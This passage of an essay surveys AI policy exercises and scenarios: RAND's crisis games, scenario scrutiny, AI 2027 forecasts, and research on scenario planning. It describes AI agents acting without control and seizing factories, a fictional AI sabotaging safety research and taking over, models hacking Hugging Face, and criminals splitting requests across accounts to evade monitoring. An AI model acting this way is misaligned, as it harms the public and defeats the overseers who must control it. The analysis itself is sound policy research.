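| **Information from developers** | The developer chose what to share | Strong, because the state can attach conditions to its money | Weak, because the developer can't see who uses the copies |

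Defence reviews and practical warnings are the most robust because they don't depend on any developer's cooperation. The duty to share information is still worth having, since a government can easily write it into a funding contract, as long as it does so before it pays.

### Two hours on the way to human-level AI

RAND's larger programme, Infinite Potential, applies the method to crises that might occur as companies approach AGI, or human-level AI. RAND's researchers expect US policy on AGI to develop from one crisis to the next rather than mainly through laws passed in advance, so they want officials to have plans ready.

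An exercise takes two hours, needs no preparation and has 10 to 16 players. They usually act as the senior members of the US National Security Council, 12 to 18 months in the future, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on the crisis, they discuss what to recommend to the president, and then the crisis changes, usually for the worse. Some groups also go back and discuss what could have prevented it.

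By October 2025 RAND had run 52 of these exercises, using nine scenarios and totalling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven, a member of the team. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page now gives the number of exercises as "hundreds" and lists policymakers, business leaders, academics and foreign partners among the players.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has already built AGI and asks the government for support. Players couldn't check either claim, and they disagreed about what to do if the claims were true. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those who worried most about AI itself were willing to give up some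 of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. The exercise clarified this disagreement, but players couldn't settle it in two hours of discussion.

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the players' response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If AI agents had acted on their own, the players needed China's help within days to stop the agents from spreading. In the second turn, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and have begun to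 take over factories, so a government that had spent the previous week preparing for war with China would have to ask it for help.

Players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered. All four groups also wanted to shut down infected machines. They concluded that the government was poorly equipped to do so, because it didn't know which machines were most vulnerable and had no arrangement with the companies that make and operate them. Two groups discussed the role of the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

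A later report, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), covers ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, and their top priority was better early warning of outbreaks. A second, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026), draws on 26 exercises about economic disruption, more than the other three series combined. Their subject is close to that of Citrini's story, but the players also had to consider a loss of technical control and of public trust in institutions.

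RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five exercises, interviews and earlier research to identify what business and civil society could do when governments are too slow. A small firm that uses AI could start by making one executive responsible for it, listing where it is used and ensuring that a person can override it. Large customers and insurers could demand evidence of safety from developers, and unions and employers could plan for job losses. These suggestions are sensible, but a reader can't tell which came from the exercises and which from the interviews.

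In Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and the European sessions, officials couldn't judge for themselves what an AI model could do, and they had no settled way to work with the companies that could make that judgment. Players in Robot Insurgency and the European sessions also found that international cooperation would take too long to arrange once the crisis had begun, so those in Robot Insurgency wanted a back channel to Beijing.

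### How much weight the results can bear

The phrase "senior officials" describes the European sessions better than some of the American ones. Smith and colleagues list who played in the four Robot Insurgency exercises:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Current or former senior officials** | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Current or former government staff** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| **Senior analysts** | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
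| **Junior analysts** | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Only 17 of the 50 players came from the two government groups, and the third exercise had just one of them. When Smith and colleagues write that participants in all exercises wanted something, they include an exercise with nine junior analysts.

RAND also chose whom to invite, so the results can't show how common a view is among officials. Even if the 50 players had been a random sample, the estimate for a view held by half of them would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Small groups are much better at finding problems than at measuring opinion. If only one player in 20 would notice a certain weakness, a single group of 12 has a 46% chance of including someone who spots it, and 50 players have a 92% chance. In Robot Insurgency, only one of the four groups raised the valid concern that the AI agents would probably have compromised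 the telephone network the government needed to coordinate its response.

A more serious weakness is that the designers choose the crisis. Shamir and colleagues' scenario gave the government no trustworthy way to test FlowGPT, and the officials then asked for a way to test models. One of the organisers, the UK AI Security Institute, does that kind of work. In Robot Insurgency the designers deliberately emphasised loss of control over AI, and the programme's donors include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who fund work on that risk. RAND says its donors have no influence over findings, but they could still affect which crises it has the money to study.

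The scenario can also change which remedy looks sensible. In 1995, participants broadly agreed that shutting down an infrastructure wouldn't work as a defence, and some doubted it was possible. Thirty years later, all four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to shut down selected machines. This may be because the machines themselves were the threat in the later scenario, though officials may also have changed their minds.

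RAND's note-takers listen for the capabilities and plans that players wish they had. Because the players don't have to pay for anything, this will nearly always produce a list of things to buy. A finance minister with €1 billion to spend on five proposals costing €400 million each would have to reject three, and the minister's reasons might be more useful than the list.

The exercises also had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether the same officials would have found as many gaps by reading a ten-page briefing and discussing it for two hours. Smith and colleagues planned a step toward a comparison by repeating the scenario with players who can quickly identify the attacker. If RAND randomly assigned groups to play with or without that ability, it could see whether the ability changed their decisions, but not whether it improved them, because what happens next is scripted.

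Officials in an exercise also don't face real consequences, so they can turn against a national AI company without losing an election or seeing a factory close. The dilemma over FlowGPT's developer still dominated discussion, which suggests that real ministers would find it even harder. But an exercise can also exaggerate confusion. A real minister has lawyers and more than two hours, so a player who says that nobody has the power to disconnect a port may just not know the law.

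The best defence of the exercises is that they are meant to find gaps, not to measure opinion or predict events. A single fire drill can reveal a locked emergency exit even if the participants are unrepresentative and know there is no fire, and someone can check the door afterwards. Similarly, an official can ask a colleague the next morning which law covers the port, or whether anyone has a list of the most exposed hospitals. If there is no list, the official has found a gap, and it hardly matters how plausible the scenario was.

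This defence is stronger for inexpensive repairs than for expensive ones. Listing whom to call at each robot manufacturer would take one official a few weeks, so a single exercise is enough to justify it. Putting a physical off switch in ten million machines at €20 each would cost €200 million, and attackers might learn to use the switches. A government would need better evidence for that, including an estimate of how often it would need the switches and a test of whether they work.

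### What governments have done since

No government appears to have publicly credited these exercises with a change in its laws, plans or institutions. The closest match is in Germany, where the National Security Council has announced an AI Security Institute, according to Grimm's *Getting frontier access*. The institute could provide the independent expertise that the officials wanted, but nothing public connects the decision to the FlowGPT session, and Germany had other reasons to act in 2026, including alarm over Mythos. Grimm wants the institute to secure government access to American frontier models, which is a different job from checking what a developer says about its risks. An institute that depends on a company for access might hesitate to criticise it.

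Some changes may be secret, including any that followed the G7's cyber exercise in May. But a government can report some changes without helping an attacker. For example, Germany, the Netherlands and France could each publish when they agreed a threshold for an AI crisis and which office applies it, while keeping the threshold secret.

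## Testing a policy proposal by writing its scenario

In RAND's exercises, the designers write the crisis and officials look for a policy. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group that forecasts AI progress, proposes starting with the policy instead. Anyone who advocates a policy would write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The group argues that many proposals for handling human-level AI fail this test.

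The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that everyone in the story is already doing what best serves their interests, given what the others are doing.

### What the stories exposed

The group's simplest example is a call for countries to develop human-level AI together and democratically. Few people would object, but anyone writing this as a story has to specify which countries vote, and on what. An advocate who can't supply those details has only an appeal to shared values, which the group calls an "applause light".

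The case for retraining displaced workers is that earlier machines created new jobs. To test it, a scenario writer could suppose that AI takes over all office work and that the workers move to manual jobs or to jobs where customers want a human. The writer then has to specify how many such jobs exist and how soon AI researchers will build robots that can do the manual ones. There may be no jobs to retrain for, whereas the problem in the British Transformation Economy scenario was how to pay for retraining.

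A third example is the goal of beating China to human-level AI. The writer Gwern asks what the United States would do with a lead of about a year. It could sabotage Chinese AI programmes, sell China a licence or just enjoy the economic growth. Until an advocate picks one, it's unclear what the country would gain by winning.

If governments that had been racing agreed to slow down, they would still have incentives to race and would look for ways around the agreement. The group found a related problem when it wrote a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. Neither country could check that the other had stopped, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. The group revised the story to include a crash programme to develop it, and changed its own policy priorities. This is the best evidence in the post that the method works, because writing the story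 changed a real plan. The other examples are simplified versions of proposals that the group already thought were weak.

The last example is legal liability for AI companies. In the scenario, an American company has an AI that speeds up its research 50-fold but may not share its developers' goals, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The group doubts that fear of a lawsuit would determine what the company does next. It accepts that liability could work against criminal misuse, since the courts would still exist afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants regulation in addition to liability.

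Even a one-page scenario is better than none, though a proposal that passes this test may still be bad. The group compares the scenario to a builder's blueprint, which is reasonable to require from every bidder but doesn't win the contract by itself.

### A 24-hour rule in its first three days

Suppose a government proposes that AI companies must report any serious attack that uses their models to the finance ministry within 24 hours. This rule, the company and the events below are invented. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a similar real proposal by Amodei, under which companies would publicly disclose "serious incidents attributed to that model".

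- **Tuesday 9 March 2027, 02:10.** Criminals with 40 accounts at an AI company called Larkspur finish a program that exploits a flaw in banks' payment software. Each account asked for one harmless-looking piece, so Larkspur's monitoring raised no alarm. **Missing: detection.** Larkspur has to report attacks but doesn't have to look for them.
- **Tuesday, 08:30.** Payments fail at three banks. They suspect a faulty update and call their software supplier, which finds the malicious program at 17:00. **Missing: detection, again.** Nobody has a duty to show the program to AI companies.
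- **Wednesday 10 March, 11:00.** Investigators suspect that AI wrote the program and ask Larkspur and four competitors. By evening Larkspur has found and blocked the 40 accounts, but the criminals may have done the decisive work with a downloaded model. **Missing: attribution.** The rule doesn't say how sure a company must be, or who decides.
- **Thursday 11 March, 10:00.** Larkspur concludes that its model wrote the program. A full report would describe a flaw that 200 other institutions haven't fixed, and the rule gives only an ordinary ministry email address. Larkspur's lawyers remove the details and send two vague paragraphs at 18:00. **Missing: a safe channel.**
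- **Thursday, 19:15.** An official reads the report. She has no power to make banks disconnect the software, and the bank supervisor won't act without the details. At 20:40 a fourth bank loses its payments. **Missing: a person with authority to act.**

Larkspur obeyed the rule, since it reported eight hours after reaching its conclusion. But the report came almost 64 hours after the criminals had finished their program. Starting the clock at the attack wouldn't help, because the deadline would have passed on Wednesday morning, almost nine hours before anyone asked Larkspur about the attack.

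Real companies can miss a problem for much longer. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and that the company discovered this only after its models had hacked Hugging Face.

The question about incentives exposes another weakness, which is that Larkspur gains by deciding slowly that its model was responsible. But if the ministry punishes late reports heavily, companies will protect themselves by reporting everything. If they send 400 alerts a day and officials can read only 60, the one that matters has a 15% chance of being read that day.

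A better rule would name a duty officer at the bank supervisor who can order banks to disconnect software. The officer could also send a suspicious program to every AI company over a tested, encrypted line, and the companies would have to search their records within four hours. In the same scenario, the officer gets the program from the supplier at 17:00 on Tuesday and warns the 200 institutions that evening, which gives the fourth bank two days to protect itself.

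That warning depends on a report from the software supplier, which the original rule didn't mention, and not on Larkspur. Larkspur can add the history of the 40 accounts, which might show whom the criminals planned to attack next. If the criminals had used only a downloaded model, there would be no such history, but the warning would still go out. The government would also have to decide how far companies may search through innocent customers' records.

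### AI 2027 and its moving dates

The group's best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Its main authors included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

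In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals one of its models in early 2027. By the end of that year, AI has improved itself until it is far better than the best humans at every mental task. OpenBrain's staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, somebody leaks the evidence to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. If they keep racing, AI gradually takes control of the economy and kills almost everyone in 2030. If they slow down, the company switches to a safer design, which works.

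Lifland said in *50* (2026), an episode of the AXRP podcast, that the authors had tried for some time to write a happier ending in which success didn't depend on solving the safety problem within a few months, but couldn't make the international politics realistic. This is the difficulty the group now wants other people to look for. In July 2026 it published a longer answer, *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which governments delay superhuman AI until 2040.

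*AI 2027* is closer to a forecast than most of the scenarios covered so far, because its authors aimed for accuracy and included figures that anyone can check. They thought 2027 was the most likely year, but Kokotajlo and Lifland gave later dates for even odds. Kokotajlo's even-odds date for AI that beats top experts at virtually every task was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Their co-author Scott Alexander described the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

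Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was at first about 65% as fast as the story predicted, and later raised this to about 75%. The best AI scored 74.5% on one programming test by mid-2025, compared with the 85% the story had predicted, but OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. A critic quoted on Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from measures such as test scores and data centres. The group's own estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, the measure that drives the plot, was only 17% of what it had predicted.

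By January 2026, the authors had moved their even-odds dates later, Kokotajlo's to December 2030 and Lifland's to January 2035. In April, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for an AI that could replace a company's programmers earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The largest change came on 10 November 2026. The research group METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times, which put the speedup from AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, by the end of 2027 a company would probably choose AI researchers alone over the best human team without AI. They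 give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

The new forecasts rely heavily on METR's report about one company, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large acceleration by November.

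For a government, the size of these revisions matters as much as the latest date. A three-year safety programme would finish in time under Kokotajlo's January forecast but could easily be too late under his November one. A planner should therefore test the programme against both dates.

### A six-week delay tested with a model

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making AI act in line with human values and intentions). Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei could extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

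The AI Futures Project tested this policy with a mathematical model of AI progress instead of a story. Lifland reported the next day that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 5–7% of its length, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, while Anthropic's other research continues.

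The same post estimates the effect of waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model for AI research. If Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait applied throughout the coming acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. The longer estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A waiting period has more effect because it applies again with each new model, whereas the six-week delay happens once.

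A story might have shown that a single delay achieves less than a repeated one, but it could hardly have shown that the difference is between days and weeks. But these figures come from a model that had just been badly wrong about the pace of research. Comparing two policies within the same model removes some of that error, though not if the model is wrong about how much pretraining matters.

The estimate also measures only lost time, while Amodei wanted the six weeks for safety work. If Anthropic's staff fixed a serious security flaw in that time, the delay could be worthwhile even if it postponed nothing. To test that, someone would have to write a story of the six weeks that covers which repairs the staff finish, who decides that the repairs are good enough, and what Anthropic does if a competitor releases a stronger model in December.

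### Who controls the plot

A scenario's writer can make almost any policy succeed or fail. Larkspur's monitoring missed the 40 accounts only because the writer chose that outcome. A supporter of the 24-hour rule could write a version in which the alarm goes off at 02:30 and the ministry warns every bank by early morning. The two sides would then disagree about whether the monitoring would detect the attack, which they could check by hiring testers to split an attack among 40 accounts and counting how often the monitoring detects it.

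The group also recommends outside reviewers and "what if?" questions. It uses tabletop exercises for the same purpose. Each player pursues the interests of a role, so the writer no longer decides what everyone does. One reader replied that leaders such as Donald Trump often act on ego or whim, so a story in which everyone follows their interests may be less realistic. The group allows people to act against their interests if the writer gives a reason.

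Opponents of a proposal can also continue its scenario themselves. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog asked in a comment which American law would let an agency enforce the group's own plan for slowing AI. The reader found no statute that explicitly mentions limits on training or computing for AI, so the agency would lack the authority to act, as the official in the ministry did.

Another objection is that one story tests only one path. The group considers this perhaps the biggest risk of its method, partly because a detailed story can seem more likely than it is. Its remedy is to write several stories with different starting points. Their results could then go into a regret table like the one in the first section. For the 24-hour rule, four short versions would cover the main cases, in which the criminals use either Larkspur's model or a downloaded one and the monitoring either detects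 them or doesn't. The original rule can give an early warning in only one of the four. *AI 2040* also needs a second path. A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked what the downsides of such a plan would be if AI progressed slowly anyway.

Some good policies are also hard to turn into a story. Suppose a safety standard lowers the yearly chance of an attack costing 10 billion from 4% to 3%. The standard saves 100 million a year on average, but in 99 years out of 100 it makes no difference to what happens. A writer who picked a typical year would conclude that the standard was useless.

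The group replies that the advocate of a modest policy should look for a story in which the policy does matter, then ask how likely that story is and how much the writer had to force the plot. This works for the safety standard if the writer can describe an attack that the standard would stop. But the writer can't tell from the story whether the chance falls to 3% or only to 3.9%, and in the second case the standard saves just 10 million a year. If the standard costs 50 million, the government has to estimate the reduction from tests or incident records before it can decide.

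## Whether scenarios and exercises improve decisions

A detailed story can seem more likely than it is. One reason psychologists have studied is the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. That can't be right, because each event happens whenever both do.

### Why a longer story seems more likely

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and gave an average of 0.47%. This was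 more than three times as high, even though relations could also be suspended without an invasion.

Tversky and Kahneman think people first estimate how likely a break in diplomatic relations would be if Russia invaded, then don't lower that estimate enough to account for the chance that it won't invade. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none could notice the contradiction, and a minister who reads a single scenario couldn't notice one either.

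Critics have argued that people in such experiments may take "probable" to mean "plausible". But many people make the same mistake when they bet. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if the sequence they picked came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The options included red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence can't come up without the shorter one, yet 65% of those playing for real money chose the longer one.

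Crisis scenarios usually have several steps. The cyberattack scenario described earlier goes from a software flaw to failed systems, missing payments, frightened customers and an official rescue. If each of these five steps had a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of all five happening would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Adding a sixth step with the same odds would make the scenario more detailed but lower its chance to about 12%.

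Judging danger by one story can also make the overall danger seem too small. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people underestimate the probability of outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. Suppose an emergency rescue of the banks could come about in ten independent ways, each with a 5% chance. No single way makes a convincing story, but the chance that at least one leads to a rescue is 40%.

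Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning, and they rated that candidate's chances higher. In a later experiment, students imagined catching an invented disease. Those given symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, came to think they were less likely to catch it. A scenario of humanoid robots blacking out the Netherlands may therefore get more attention than one in which staff slowly forget how to work without AI.

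### Plausible stories and probable ones

Scenario writers reply that they want to find consequences, not estimate probabilities. Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* supports this reply with the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who judged possible futures by how much they would surprise people. In his theory, a chain of events is only as surprising as its most surprising step. A story made of five unsurprising steps is therefore unsurprising, even if each step has a 70% chance of following from the last and the whole story has a probability of only 17%. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can both stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities.

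The distinction is sound, but readers often lose sight of it. The forecasters in Istanbul worked with scenarios and still made the mistake. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* describes experiments in which specialists worked through detailed scenarios for Canada or Japan. Afterward, they raised their estimates for so many scenarios that the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. The effect was strongest among the open-minded experts, who were otherwise the better forecasters. Investors sold the shares named in Citrini's story even though they had read that it was not a prediction.

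Rewording a question helps more than adding a disclaimer. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group is part of the first, but 65% of the students gave it a higher figure. Only 25% did so when the question was how many of 100 men belonged to each group, and only 11% when they also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. A ministry could likewise ask, "Of 100 countries in our position, how many will lose access to foreign AI within five years, and how many will lose it because of sanctions?"

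### What experiments on scenario planning have measured

Organisations have used scenarios for decades, but researchers have rarely tested them. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls the many published success stories extremely weak evidence, because they show nothing about the method's limits. A field study linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but this may be because strong companies have more time for it. For *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) searched for experiments on how scenarios affect managers' judgment and found only three, all with students.

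Two of these measured confidence and reached opposite results. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) found that his business students gave wider ranges around their forecasts of figures such as profit margins after using scenarios, which suggests that they had become less confident. He thinks scenarios use one bias against another, because their persuasive detail makes overconfident people take other futures seriously. But he had no control group, so thinking about the question a second time might have had the same effect. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) did have a control group, and their psychology students became more confident in fifty-year forecasts of matters such as Chicago's murder rate.

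A wider range isn't necessarily better. An official who is 90% sure that a payment outage would last between two and six hours might, after reading scenarios, widen this to between one hour and three days. To find out whether the new range is better, someone would have to collect many such ranges and check whether about 90% of them contained the true answer.

The third experiment tested for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcome is described in another way. For example, a plan that keeps 90 of 100 banks open sounds better than one that lets ten fail. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) found that scenario planning reduced this bias among 252 graduate management students, and that it improved the quality of their decisions more than traditional planning tools did. But the students rated that quality themselves, according to Phadnis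 and colleagues, and people who have just spent hours on an exercise may overrate its benefits.

Phadnis and colleagues asked experts, including company owners, transport executives and government planners, to judge whether to make real investments in roads, railways and docks over the next 30 years. They did this at a state transport department and an ocean port in the United States. The researchers grouped the experts by type of employer, then randomly assigned each person within a group to one scenario. In the morning, the experts discussed their scenario and used poker chips to divide 100 points among the investments. In the afternoon, they saw all the scenarios and compared their verdicts. They answered the same questions before the workshop, after the first scenario and at the end.

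Average confidence at the port rose only from 81.1% to 81.4%, but 198 of 285 judgments had changed by the end. After the morning, the changes tended to follow the scenario. Of the changed judgments about investments that a group had found useful in its scenario, 63% had become more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgments. This comparison is partly circular, because the experts whose opinions changed had also voted on which investments were useful. A cleaner test would compare how groups with different scenarios judged the same dock.

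Even so, an exercise built around one crisis may bias the officials who take part. After spending a day on a cyberattack, they may think more highly of cyber defences, whether or not these are the best use of the money. A single scenario also has less influence on people who are already certain of their judgment, who may need it most. Experts who had been certain of a judgment beforehand changed it only 37% of the time, about half the average rate.

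In a third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose between paying for specific projects and more flexible ways of spending the money. The least flexible option received 65% of their recommendations before the scenarios and 50% afterwards. The result is less certain than it would be if the 351 recommendations had each come from a different person. None of the three workshops had a control group, and the experts weren't accountable for their advice. Paying for a specific project can also be better than keeping the money flexible, for example when a port needs to replace a broken crane.

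*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017) compared scenarios with forecasts in an experiment on managing a fishery under great uncertainty. Participants recommended a management strategy with the help of a decision tool that used either scenarios or forecasts. Those given scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often, largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases. Whether that is an improvement depends on how reliable the estimated odds are, as with the three policies in the first section.

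Scenarios can also make judgments worse. In a production-planning experiment, people who received best-case and worst-case scenarios made less accurate forecasts and set production further from the best level. They seemed to rely on whichever scenario matched the latest figure and to discount the other. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports that people made more extreme forecasts from a scenario, and felt more confident in them, if they had also seen its opposite. An official who reads the British Take-Off scenario alongside Slow Burn might therefore expect more drastic changes from Take-Off than one who reads only Take-Off.

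The most encouraging result comes from a business simulation in which players had to abandon a strategy that had stopped working. *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) found that players who had imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore to switch to the winning one. This is better evidence than a self-rating because the game had a right answer. But the exercise helped less if players had done very well with the old strategy, and it may be just as hard to persuade a bank that has contained every cyberattack so far to change its approach.

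### Four years of Intelligence Rising

Evidence about AI exercises comes mostly from the people who run them. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, report on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about a race to build AI as transformative as farming or the steam engine. Three facilitators ran the games for a total of almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024. A typical game had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. In each turn, the teams chose policies and divided their research effort, sometimes in secret, and a facilitator decided what happened. If a team deployed the most advanced AI, a dice roll usually helped decide whether it was safe.

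The facilitators repeatedly saw teams steal one another's research and governments act late. Rivals often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, and good endings almost always required them to coordinate. No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game and many players knew the risks well.

Some of these patterns follow from the rules. The designers deliberately made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, so it is not surprising that governments struggled to keep up. The players' refusal to delay is more informative, because they were free to choose otherwise. If 40 of the games offered the choice, and teams were willing to delay one time in ten, the chance that none would delay is only about 1.5%, so luck is a poor explanation.

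But players who want to win before the session ends have an incentive to gamble, and real executives don't have that incentive. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 shows that a company will sometimes give up time for safety, but Anthropic postponed training a model, while the game involved releasing a finished one.

The facilitators' memories are also a weak record. They filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. Each of the three listed lessons separately before a colleague who hadn't run the games helped to combine the lists. This was a useful precaution, but the facilitators had already been exchanging impressions for years. They acknowledge that they also designed the game, decided the outcomes and helped to write the paper. Most players were young, well educated and from Europe or North America. All five conference games took place at effective altruism events, and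 many members of that movement work on AI risk.

After four years, the facilitators were more worried that an AI race could lead to war, and more willing to accept China winning such a race if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. They believe many players also came to take rapid change more seriously and to be humbler about their plans. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe these claims about players as impressions and mention a separate study with surveys and interviews.

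Such impressions are a good source of research questions, but they can't show that anyone later made a better decision. As with RAND's exercises, participants may change their minds only because of what the designers put into the exercise.

### What Britain did after Exercise Cygnus

*Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* recommends studying failures carefully to learn where scenario planning stops working. Britain's preparations for a pandemic are an unusually well-documented failure. In October 2016, more than 900 people from ministries, the health service, local emergency services and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, which lasted three days and was set in the seventh week of a severe influenza pandemic. In the scenario, up to half the population could fall ill, and 200,000 to 400,000 people could die.

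Participants concluded that Britain's plans and resources were not sufficient for such a pandemic. Among other things, they doubted whether social care could cope if hospitals discharged patients early to free up beds. In the spring of 2020, hospitals discharged thousands of patients to care homes, many without a Covid test.

Exercise Cygnus led to 22 recommendations, and the government had completed eight by June 2020. The Covid-19 Inquiry heard that much of the work had slowed or stopped because officials were preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. Cygnus did lead officials to draft emergency legislation, which gave the government a head start on the Coronavirus Act of March 2020.

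Completing all 22 would still have left large gaps. In its first report, published in July 2024, the Inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had planned mainly for coping with the effects of influenza and too little for stopping a different disease from spreading. Cygnus started in the seventh week, when the virus was already widespread, so participants had little reason to practise containing it. In February 2016, officials had held a smaller exercise called Alice about MERS, another coronavirus. They discussed quarantine and contact tracing, but Britain still had no large-scale contact tracing system when Covid arrived.

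A rough calculation shows how much follow-through matters. If an exercise uncovers 60% of the serious weaknesses in a plan and the government repairs 8 out of every 22 uncovered, it repairs about 22% of the total. An exercise that uncovered every serious weakness would raise this to 36% at the same repair rate, but repairing 80% of the weaknesses found by the original exercise would raise it to 48%. After an exercise like Cygnus, a government might therefore gain more from hiring people to carry out the recommendations than from writing a better scenario.

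The Inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. It also recommended that the government publish a report within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six. The G7's finance ministries could follow the same rule and publish how many fixes they promised, which office is responsible for each, and how many they have completed.

### Putting probabilities on early signs

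Unlike scenarios, forecasting tournaments produce a record of who was right. The organisers ask many people the same precise questions, each with a deadline, and score the answers. In tournaments that the American intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored from 2011, some volunteers were consistently more accurate than others, and a short training course improved forecasts.

But forecasters answer only the questions they are asked, and a good record in one field may not carry over to another. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that in a large tournament in 2022, experts and professional forecasters underestimated AI progress on every question about capabilities and computing due to be settled in 2024 or 2025. The designers of Intelligence Rising had made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, so that players would take rapid change seriously, and that pace turned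 out to be surprisingly accurate. This shows the value of considering a future that most forecasters think unlikely, although one lucky choice is no reason to prefer games to forecasts.

In a 2020 Foreign Affairs article, Tetlock and the historian Peter Scoblic proposed combining scenario planning with forecasting. Planners first write scenarios, then identify early signs that would show which one the world is moving towards. They turn each sign into a question with a deadline and give it to forecasters.

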